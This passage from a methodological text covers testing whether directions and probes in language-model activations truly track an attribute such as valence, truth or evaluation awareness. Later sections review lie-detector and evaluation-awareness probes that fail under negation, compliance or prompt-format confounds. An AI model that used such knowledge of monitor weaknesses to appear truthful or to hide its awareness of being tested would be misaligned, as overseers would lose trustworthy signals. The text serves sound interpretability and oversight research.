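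The comparison within methods is harder to pass, and Campbell and Fiske expected most tests to fail it. The valence direction fails because its projections correlate more strongly with the dominance direction's projections (0.78) than with valence ratings (0.70). This failure is less serious if pleasant words tend to be powerful. But 0.78 is well above the correlations between each direction's projections and the other attribute's ratings (0.55 and 0.60), so the projections may share something else, such as a response to word frequency or overlapping example texts.

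Valence and dominance are positively correlated throughout, and concreteness is nearly unrelated to both. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a profile-similarity index that measures how similar such patterns are. A researcher lists the correlations between attributes under each method, then correlates the two lists. Kozlowski and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 between the model's correlations and the survey's is an index of this kind. It fell to 0.73 when they computed the model's correlations over its whole vocabulary.

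The original rules also have no significance tests, and they don't correct the correlations for noise in the ratings. Marsh and colleagues measure each attribute with several indicators, such as separate questionnaire items, which lets them estimate the correlations without noise. They then test whether the correlations between measures of the same attribute are higher on average than the others. Extra indicators are easy to get for directions, since a researcher can build each direction several times from separate sets of texts.

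### What to expect from a control

If valence and dominance ratings correlate at 0.72, a direction that follows only valence will also correlate with dominance. By the product rule for shared factors, with valence as the factor, the expected correlation is

r(d,C) = r(d,T) · r(T,C) = 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.50

where d is the direction's projections, T the target ratings and C the control ratings. A researcher who hoped for zero would reject a perfectly selective direction. In this case she would be hoping for something impossible, because correlations of 0.70 and 0.72 force the third correlation to be at least 0.01.

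The valence direction correlates with dominance at 0.55, slightly more than expected. Noise in the valence ratings may explain some of the excess. To allow for it, the researcher divides the expected correlation by the reliability of the valence ratings. The full averages in the valence norms of Warriner and colleagues have a reliability of about 0.96, which raises the expected correlation to 0.53.

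The dominance direction doesn't follow dominance alone or valence alone. If it followed only dominance, its correlation with valence should be 0.58 × 0.72 = 0.42, but the observed value is 0.60. If it followed only valence, its correlation with dominance should be 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.43, but the observed value is 0.58.

### Testing the difference between two correlations

A common mistake is to test each correlation against zero and conclude that they differ if only one is significant. Suppose a direction correlates with valence at 0.32 and with dominance at 0.27 over 45 emotions. The first correlation is significant (p = 0.03) and the second isn't (p = 0.07), but a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.65. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable*, a comparison of the available tests, calls this mistake "malpractice". Westfall and Yarkoni (2016),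 in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, analysed the same reasoning applied to two regression coefficients. Even when both predictors are equally good, this reasoning can produce an apparent difference in 50 to 65% of studies at the worst sample sizes.

A direct test has to take into account that both correlations use the same projections, and that the two sets of ratings are themselves correlated. E. J. Williams published the usual one in 1959:

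t = (r₁ − r₂) · √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³) ]

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the projections' correlations with the two attributes, r̄ is their average, r₁₂ is the correlation between the attributes, and t has n − 3 degrees of freedom. For the valence direction, K is 0.2435 and

t = 0.15 × √(514.28/0.499) = 4.8

so the difference between 0.70 and 0.55 is far too large to be chance. For the dominance direction, the difference of 0.02 between 0.60 and 0.58 gives a t of only 0.6.

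*Tests for comparing elements of a correlation matrix* (Steiger, 1980) reviews such tests and identifies the ones to avoid. A version based on Steiger's equations first applies Fisher's transformation to both correlations, and gives z = 4.7 for the valence direction. If the researcher had treated the two correlations as coming from separate samples, z would have been only 3.0. *Calculation for the Test of the Difference* (2013), an online calculator, takes the three correlations and the number of stimuli. The free R package *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) also gives a confidence interval for the difference.

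For Spearman correlations, the researcher can convert all three variables to ranks and apply Williams's test. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, did this and added a bootstrap interval for the difference between the correlations. Each of its 10,000 resamples kept each patient's measurements together. A study of directions would likewise keep each word's projection and ratings together.

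A significant difference is still weak evidence of selectivity, because a direction that mixed valence with a good deal of dominance would also correlate more with valence than with dominance. With the 13,915 words in Warriner and colleagues' norms, even the dominance direction's difference of 0.02 would be significant, with a t of about 4.

### Partial correlation and regression

Partial correlation comes closer to the question of selectivity. The researcher predicts both the projections and the valence ratings from dominance, keeps the errors of each prediction, and correlates them. The result is the agreement between projections and valence that dominance can't account for, at least in a straight-line sense. Only the three correlations are necessary:

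r(d,T | C) = [r(d,T) − r(d,C) · r(T,C)] / √[(1 − r(d,C)²)(1 − r(T,C)²)]

For the valence direction, with valence as T and dominance as C, this gives

(0.70 − 0.55 × 0.72) / √[(1 − 0.3025)(1 − 0.5184)] = 0.304/0.580 = 0.52

Swapping T and C gives the partial correlation with dominance. The table also includes the weights from a regression that predicts the projections from both attributes, with all variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

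| | Valence direction | Dominance direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with dominance | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Partial correlation with valence | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Partial correlation with dominance | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Regression weight of valence | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Regression weight of dominance | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The valence direction has a strong partial correlation with valence and almost none with dominance (0.09), as a selective direction should. With 300 words, however, the 95% interval for the dominance correlation runs from −0.02 to 0.20, so the direction could still contain a modest amount of information specific to dominance.

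For the dominance direction, both partial correlations are clearly above zero. This could mean that the direction mixes valence and dominance, but one that followed only a general good–bad factor would produce similar numbers. If it correlated with that factor at 0.70, and the two sets of ratings each correlated with the factor at 0.85, its correlations with valence and dominance would both be about 0.60 and its partial correlations about 0.30. Westfall and Yarkoni describe the same problem in psychology, where researchers infer that two constructs are distinct because each predicts an outcome when they control for the other. They calculate that, with 300 observations, two measures of the same construct pass this test more than 65% of the time if both have a reliability of 0.8 and the construct correlates with the outcome at 0.5.

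Regression can include many controls at once, including properties that need no raters, such as word length and the logarithm of word frequency. It also shows how much each attribute adds. Valence ratings alone explain 49.0% of the variance in projections onto the valence direction, and adding dominance ratings raises this to 49.4%. For the dominance direction, valence ratings alone explain 36% of the variance, and adding dominance ratings raises this to 41%.

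Each closely related control makes the regression weights less precise. A correlation of 0.72 between two attributes increases the standard errors of their weights by a factor of about 1.4, and a correlation of 0.93 increases them by a factor of about 2.7. A regression also removes only the linear effects of a control unless the researcher adds nonlinear terms. If very pleasant and very unpleasant words are both high in arousal, for instance, an arousal direction will correlate with how far a word's valence is from neutral, and controlling for valence alone won't remove this correlation. Adding the square of the valence rating, measured from the middle of the scale, would remove most of it.

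### When the control ratings are noisy

Controlling for a set of ratings doesn't fully control for the attribute they measure. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation was still 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, ice cream sales wrongly appeared to help predict deaths after heat was taken into account.

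The same thing happens to directions. Suppose a direction follows only dominance and correlates with it at 0.70. If dominance and valence correlate at 0.72, the direction correlates with valence at 0.504, entirely through dominance. With noise-free dominance ratings, its partial correlation with valence would be zero. But if the dominance ratings have a reliability of 0.8, both of their correlations shrink by a factor of √0.8, to 0.626 with the direction and 0.644 with valence. The partial correlation becomes

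(0.504 − 0.626 × 0.644) / √[(1 − 0.626²)(1 − 0.644²)] = 0.101/0.597 = 0.17

With 300 words, this is significant (p = 0.003). A researcher who named the direction "valence" would report that it predicts valence even after controlling for dominance, although the direction contains no information specific to valence.

| Reliability of the dominance ratings | False partial correlation with valence | Words needed to make it significant |
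|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | about 9,700 |
| 0.87 | 0.12 | about 280 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | about 135 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | about 45 |

The full averages for dominance have a reliability of about 0.98 in the NRC lexicon and about 0.87 in Warriner and colleagues' norms. Both sets contain more than enough words to make the false correlation significant. Unlike many errors, this one becomes more likely as the sample grows. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that, with a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate is 9% for 300 observations and 25% for 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations in the larger sample.

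They recommend structural equation models, which include the noise in each measure as part of the model. If the reliability of a measure is unknown, the researcher can run the model for a range of assumed values and see where the conclusion changes. With one target and one control, she can find this point by hand. The partial correlation with the target disappears when the reliability of the control ratings equals

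r(d,C) · r(T,C) / r(d,T)

For the valence direction, the break-even reliability, at which noise in the dominance ratings would explain the whole partial correlation with valence, is 0.55 × 0.72/0.70 = 0.57. Published dominance norms are much more reliable than that, so noise can't explain the correlation. For the direction that follows only dominance, the formula gives 0.626 × 0.644/0.504 = 0.80, exactly the reliability of the ratings, so noise explains the whole result. A paper can report the break-even value and the known reliability together in one line.

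Even perfectly reliable ratings may miss part of the attribute. Westfall and Yarkoni point out that researchers who control for income usually mean income or social position in general, not the answer to one survey question. Likewise, raters may agree almost perfectly on the dominance of isolated words, but a model may represent something broader, such as which person in a story has power over the others. Controlling for the word ratings would then leave some of this broader attribute in the projections.

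### Removing concreteness from word vectors

A researcher can also remove the control attribute from a model's vectors before computing the agreement with people. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, did this to find out how much of the agreement between people and language models about word similarity comes from both distinguishing concrete words from abstract ones. They gave 40 German speakers three nouns at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Together, the participants judged all 9,880 triplets of 40 nouns. Two nouns counted as similar if people usually picked the third as the odd one out. For the models, the researchers measured similarity as the cosine between the words' fixed vectors, taken before the first layer.

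Across the 780 noun pairs, the rank correlation between human and model similarities ranged from 0.14 for a German GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word. People tended to find two nouns less similar the more they differed in rated concreteness, with a partial correlation of 0.53 after controlling for word frequency, length and similarity of spelling. The same partial correlation was lower for the models, ranging from 0.06 for GPT-2 to 0.30 for fastText, another model with fixed vectors.

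To remove concreteness, the researchers trained a ridge regression on about 770 other nouns to predict every number in a word's vector from its concreteness. They subtracted the predictions from the vectors of the 40 test nouns and recomputed the similarities. Agreement with people fell by 20.6% on average and by 26% for word2vec. The drop was significant for all five models under Williams's test. Removing frequency, length or spelling similarity in the same way always changed the agreement by less than 7.6%.

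Iaia and colleagues conclude that concreteness substantially drives the agreement between people and models. Removing concreteness reduced that agreement by about a fifth, so the conclusion is fair if "substantially" can describe an effect of that size. The true share may be somewhat larger. The concreteness values they removed came from an automatic method and correlated at 0.86 with their participants' own ratings, so by Westfall and Yarkoni's argument, some concreteness probably stayed in the vectors.

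The contrast with the other attributes is less convincing. The researchers chose all their nouns from the cluster of words that varied most in concreteness, and only used ones with five to nine letters. Length therefore had little chance to matter, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Frequency had a better chance because they deliberately picked eight frequent and eight infrequent nouns.

Imageability is the closest alternative to concreteness, and the two correlate at 0.93 over these nouns. Removing imageability lowered the agreement less than removing concreteness did. But that correlation leaves only 14% of the variance in one attribute independent of the other, so 40 nouns can hardly show which of the two matters. The significance tests also seem to treat the 780 pairs as independent observations, although each noun appears in 39 of them. That probably makes the p-values too small.

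### Removing the control from a direction

A direction that follows the control too closely may still be useful if the researcher can take the control out. The simplest method, orthogonalisation, subtracts the part of the direction that lies along the control direction and rescales the rest to unit length:

w′ = w − (w · c)c

where w is the target direction and c the control direction, both of length 1. The result is perpendicular to c, but its scores may still correlate with those on c. In the earlier two-coordinate example, words varied three times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, the kind–cruel direction was (3, 1)/√10 and the beautiful–ugly direction was (3, −1)/√10. Orthogonalising the kindness direction gives (1, 3)/√10. This is perpendicular to beautiful–ugly, but the words' scores on the two directions still correlate at 0.62.

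To make the scores uncorrelated, the researcher replaces w · c with the slope from a regression of the kindness scores on the beauty scores. In the example, this changes the multiplier from 0.80 to 0.98. The new direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. Its scores are uncorrelated with the beauty scores, but their correlation with the original kindness scores is only 0.22. The researcher has isolated the part she wanted if the first coordinate was general pleasantness that had nothing to do with kindness, but she has discarded most of the target if people regard pleasantness as part of being kind.

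When two attributes overlap, removing one from a score unavoidably lowers the score's agreement with ratings of the other. Valence and dominance ratings correlate at 0.72, so even a score that matched valence ratings perfectly would correlate with them at only √(1 − 0.72²) = 0.69 after the researcher removed everything that dominance ratings could predict. A drop in agreement therefore doesn't prove that the removal damaged the score.

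Orthogonalisation can also introduce a new error. In the invented matrix, the valence and dominance projections correlate at 0.78. If the researcher regresses the dominance projections out of the valence projections, the correlation with valence ratings falls from 0.70 to 0.37 and the correlation with dominance ratings from 0.55 to 0.16. This overcorrects for dominance, even though the improved ratio between the two correlations looks like a gain in selectivity. A direction that follows only valence, and correlates with it at 0.37, should correlate with dominance at 0.37 × 0.72 = 0.27. The cleaned direction correlates with dominance at only 0.16, and its partial correlation with dominance is −0.17, further from zero than the original 0.09. Among equally pleasant words, it now gives lower scores to the more dominant ones. This happens because the dominance projections also reflect valence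 to a large degree, so regressing them out removed much more than dominance.

Before removing a control, a researcher should test the control direction in the same way as the target direction. She should estimate the slope on the construction texts, then recompute both partial correlations on new stimuli. Removal is easiest to justify for properties such as word frequency or text length, which aren't part of the meaning of valence. For a closely related attribute such as dominance, it is usually safer to keep the original direction and report its correlation with the control alongside the expected value. Separating valence from dominance requires matched stimuli, such as a story about a contented but helpless character.

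## Control stimuli and chance baselines

Valence and dominance ratings are correlated in published norms, and statistical control can only partly separate them. Researchers who select or write their own stimuli can make the two vary independently before computing any correlations with a direction. They also need a chance baseline, the score expected from a direction with no information about the attribute, because that score can be well above zero.

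### Matched lists, minimal pairs and crossed designs

Matched lists are groups of stimuli that differ on the target attribute but have the same distribution on a suspected confound. To match for dominance, a researcher pairs each pleasant word with an unpleasant word that has nearly the same dominance rating. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, matched for text length because the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages had a median of 113. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group.

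Noisy ratings make matching less exact than it looks. Suppose pleasant words average 6 on dominance, unpleasant words average 4, and the researcher picks words rated 5 from both groups. Some of the pleasant words are rated 5 only because their raters happened to score them low. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.87 within each group, the true averages of the selected words are about 5.13 and 4.87, so the two groups still differ slightly in dominance.

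A minimal pair is two texts that are identical except for one small change that alters the target attribute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that come close to this to find a direction for whether a model is being tested. Each pair presents the same task once as a user's request and once as part of a test. The pairs match in style, length and topic, and the paper says the direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. That is reasonable for the matched features, but any remaining difference between the two texts, even in a minimal pair, is a possible confound. For example, a direction that responded only to words such as "benchmark" would also separate these pairs.

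A 2 × 2 design crosses the target with the confound, so that every combination occurs equally often. Here is a small invented set for valence and dominance, with invented projections in brackets:

| | She is in control | Others are in control |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | "She planned the trip for them, and she loved it." (2.0) | "They planned the trip for her, and she loved it." (1.4) |
| Unpleasant | "She planned the trip for them, and she hated it." (−1.2) | "They planned the trip for her, and she hated it." (−2.2) |

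The effect of valence is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, 1.7 − (−1.7) = 3.4. The effect of dominance is the average of the left column minus the average of the right, 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. The direction therefore responds to dominance, but only about a quarter as strongly as to valence. The two attributes are uncorrelated in this set, so a direction that followed only valence would have a dominance effect of zero. On the ordinary words in the previous section, the same direction would have had a correlation of 0.50 with dominance.

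One template is weak evidence, so the researcher should write at least twenty, compute both effects for each, and treat the templates as her sample. She should also have people rate the sentences, since readers may feel that someone who loves a trip is more in control of it. Some of the templates should express pleasure in other ways, because this set can't separate valence from the words "loved" and "hated".

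*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether grammaticality probes were detecting implausibility, since ungrammatical sentences often also sound implausible. The researchers trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on both plausible and implausible ones. Plausibility explained very little of the probes' performance, as accuracy was on average only 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences. Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34.

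### Doses, negations and other people's moods

Sofroniew and colleagues used several controls of this kind on their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their Tylenol prompts, which Hong later repeated on Llama, only the dose changes, from safe to dangerous. The emotion scores changed with the dose, whereas a vector that responded only to frightening words would have given every version about the same score.

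In another version, the user feels great, says all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared doses of 1,000 and 8,000 mg. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector scored higher for the larger dose, and the gap was widest at the colon just before the reply. Since the user is equally cheerful in both versions, the mood the user expresses can't explain the gap.

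This control leaves one confound, the size of the number. A vector that scored every large number as frightening would pass the Tylenol test. To rule this out, the stimulus set needs templates in which a larger number is reassuring, such as "The lifeboat has food for 8 more days". The researcher can then average the effect of danger over both kinds of template.

Other prompts keep all the emotional words and change only who they apply to. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that refers back to both. The words alone don't determine which emotion belongs to whom. When the text returned to one of the people, the vector for that person's emotion was weakly active in early layers but more active in later ones. This is good evidence that the late-layer vectors reflect more than nearby words.

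The near-zero scores for negated emotions in late layers are correct. Strongly negative scores would suggest the opposite emotion, but someone who isn't happy isn't necessarily sad.

The last control separates the user's mood from the tone of the coming reply. These are usually similar, so a high "sad" score before a reply could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts where the two should differ. In one, a user who hasn't slept for 24 hours plans to drive through the night to save on a hotel. These prompts, with replies only 20 tokens long, produced the earlier correlations of 0.11 between the end of the user's message and the colon, and 0.87 between the colon and the reply.

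The correlation of 0.87 may be somewhat inflated. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight conversations. The correlation seems to pool several emotions, and if it does, an emotion that is high both at the colon and in the reply regardless of the prompt would raise it. Subtracting each emotion's average over the eight prompts before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

### Truth and probability

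A direction that seems to represent truth might only track probability, because language models learn to predict text and true statements are often more probable than false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between truth and the log-probability of the text in LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and 0.95 for statements about the meaning of Spanish words. For negated versions of the same statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. For example, "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the statement false.

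Affirmative and negated statements together therefore cross truth with probability:

| | Probable | Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | Paris is not in Australia. |
| False | Paris is not in France. | Paris is in Australia. |

*What BERT is not* (2019) contains similar sentences, such as "A robin is not a tree", from a 1983 study of how negation changes people's expectations.

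Marks and Tegmark also built a direction for probability by training probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts to distinguish those ending with the most likely next token from those ending with the 100th most likely. These probes accurately classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false, but they did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. If they had failed only because the texts were unfamiliar, they would have been right about half the time, not less. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better, at least in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text, which seems right for simple factual statements.

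Another of their experiments shows how much the test stimuli matter. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards "TRUE". A score of 1 means the answers reached the level for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction built from city statements scored 0.77, and the probability direction scored 0.70. But they used the statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so the test could hardly distinguish truth from probability.

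Models may also learn to represent truth because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line, because this helped it predict what came next. On this account, a truth direction should help predict later text, so a researcher should require only that it doesn't track the probability of the statement itself, not that it be unrelated to prediction in general.

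### Truth under negation

Adding "not" to a factual statement reverses its label, so negation is a sharper test for truth than for emotion. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier lie detector on LLaMA 30b. The detector, a small neural network trained on activations, was more flexible than a single direction. They trained it on several topics and tested it on the remaining one.

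| Test statements | Last layer | 4th from last | 8th from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Negated facts | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Negated facts, after training on all original statements and on negated company statements | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |

Accuracy fell below one half on the negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not more widely. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 0.17 to 0.19, because it would get wrong nearly everything it had previously got right. The actual accuracies of about 0.4 suggest that the probes accounted for negation only partly.

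A model proposed by Bürger and colleagues in 2024 explains how such reversals can happen. It writes a statement's average activation as

a = μ + τ · t_G + τp · t_P

where μ is a mean, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G points towards truth in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses when the statement contains "not". Half the difference between true and false is t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. The inner product of the two is

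(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and a direction built from affirmative statements ranks negated statements backwards. If the two vectors are equally long, the direction can't separate true negated statements from false ones. It ranks them correctly only if t_G is longer.

All three cases occur within a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a truth direction on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the direction separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUC on negated statements was about 0, meaning that it scored almost every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, it worked on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer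 7, the polarity-dependent vector t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general vector t_G for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and t_G accounted for more in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were first opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned. However, Levinstein and Herrmann used very late layers, so their probes probably didn't fail because of a poor choice of layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests, based on tests of models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks. The paper used a lenient criterion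 for success, counting any AUC above 0.5.

The simplest remedy is to build the direction from both affirmative and negated statements, so that t_P cancels. *Social Priors* (2026) did this in Qwen3-32B with 1,416 statements about cities and Spanish words, half of them negated. It then tested the same direction, unchanged, in 15 models on 200 new statements. The AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But at a threshold that accepted only 1% of false statements, the direction classified only half of the true ones as true in the median model. An AUC of 0.96 is good evidence that a direction ranks true statements above false ones, but it doesn't guarantee a usable detector.

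A direction that passes one control may still fail another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a probe based on the same approach for three confounds. The probe scored 0.982 on the test for text likelihood, 0.621 on the test for a persona's beliefs and 0.070 on the test for compliance. The study describes scores of about 0.6 on a related test as close to chance, so 0.070 suggests a nearly complete reversal.

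Poulis and colleagues also found that when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one obtained without the question. A direction trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A direction trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model's activations did contain information about whether those statements were correct. The harder statements were also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that length or other surface features may explain part of the gap.

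### Evaluation awareness and prompt format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Many researchers study it with probes trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. But benchmark questions, unlike chat messages, have a rigid format, often with four lettered answers. Devbunova crossed purpose (test or real use) with format (benchmark or chat) using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

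| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the unmodified chat messages. It classified nearly all the rewritten messages as evaluation, with almost the same results from layer 8 to layer 31. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template, not the style. Devbunova also found that some of the rewritten questions accidentally contained answers. Removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%, so leaked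 answers can't explain the result.

The study shows convincingly that a standard probe can rely on format, but its evidence that better training fixes the problem is weaker. The second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt and tested on prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise the sources, including the style of the model that rewrote the chat messages. A fair test would use new benchmarks and messages rewritten by a different model.

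The intended labels are also debatable. The opening line of a dialogue may not look like a test to anyone, while a chat message turned into a multiple-choice question probably does. If human readers would make the same "mistakes" as the standard probe, the probe may be a reasonable detector of what looks like a test, but it can't detect whether a prompt actually is one. Ratings from readers would help settle which attribute each cell of the design varies.

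### Choosing a baseline

Even with well-designed stimuli, a direction that doesn't represent the concept may agree with human ratings to some extent. Running baseline directions through the same test as the real one measures how much. Each baseline below keeps some features of the real procedure and removes others.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a clearly better result rules out |
|---|---|---|
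| Random direction | The test stimuli and their activations | Almost any direction would have done as well |
| Random direction drawn from the activation covariance | Also the dimensions along which activations vary most | Following the largest sources of variation is enough |
| Direction refitted on shuffled labels | The texts and the whole fitting procedure | The procedure found the agreement by chance |
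| Unrelated concept, same recipe | The prompts, the writer and the text format | The recipe produces the agreement whatever the concept |
| Untrained network | The architecture and tokenizer | Shared tokens and the probe's own learning are enough |
| Static word embeddings | Each word's ordinary associations | Word associations are enough, without context |

The usual way to compare a result with a set of baseline directions is to count how many do at least as well as the real one:

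p = (1 + number of baselines at least as good)/(1 + number of baselines)

With 999 baselines, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the researcher chose the real direction's sign or layer by looking at the results, each baseline's sign or layer must be chosen the same way.

### Random directions and the activation covariance

A researcher can easily make a random direction by drawing each number from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to unit length. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random ones whose numbers matched the trained probe's statistics, and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. The simple rules may be harder to beat, because a prompt's length can reveal a lot about its source.

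Ordinary random directions can be too weak a baseline. Activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, and a difference of means tends to follow the high-variance ones. A random direction drawn from the activation covariance also tends to follow them. To make one, the researcher multiplies each centred activation by its own random number and adds up the results.

Suppose one component holds 20% of the variance in the activations, and the other 80% is spread evenly over 800 components. The table shows the typical size of the correlation between a random direction and an attribute that lies exactly along one component:

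| Where the attribute lies | Ordinary random direction | Drawn from the covariance |
|---|---|---|
| The large component | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| One of the small components | 0.02 | 0.005 |

If the attribute lies along the large component, the researcher's labels contributed almost nothing, because a correlation of 0.98 would be typical of directions that follow the main variation in the texts. The model may still represent the attribute, and the attribute may matter a lot in these stimuli. But the high correlation gives no reason to prefer the researcher's direction to other directions that follow the same variation. If the attribute lies along a small component, both baselines are close to zero, so even a modest correlation is hard to get by chance.

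### Shuffled labels

To make a shuffled-label baseline, a researcher randomly reassigns the labels of the construction texts, refits the direction using every step of the original procedure, including the choice of layer, and tests it against the true ratings of the test stimuli. For a difference of means, this is almost the same as drawing a random direction from the covariance of the activations, since the difference between the means of two random halves of the texts is also a random combination of activations. For a probe, the two baselines can differ considerably, because a probe gives less weight to large sources of variation that don't help predict the labels.

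Shuffling the labels tests for chance but not for confounds. In the earlier example of weddings and hospitals, shuffling breaks the labels' link to topic as well as their link to pleasantness, so a direction that follows only topic would easily beat this baseline.

Researchers can control for a known confound by shuffling labels only among examples that share the same value of it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning can help it solve the task when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of the shuffled-label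 control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes. A researcher worried about topic can likewise shuffle labels within each topic, if the topics contain both pleasant and unpleasant texts.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn a task by itself from almost any vectors that identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. They used ELMo, an early model that computes word vectors in context, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. Their measure of selectivity is

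selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

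Hewitt and Liang's selectivity differs from selectivity against control attributes because it compares real labels with meaningless ones rather than with a meaningful alternative. Suppose a direction named "valence" follows only dominance. It may still separate pleasant from unpleasant words with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.50 for random labels. By their method, adapted to AUC, its selectivity is 0.25, even though it contains nothing specific to valence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the target property.

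Control tasks are also less useful when all the test words are new. A probe can't predict the random tag of a word that wasn't in its training data, so its accuracy on the control task falls to chance. Selectivity is then the accuracy on the real task minus chance. The method is most informative when the same words occur in the training and test sets, as they do in ordinary text.

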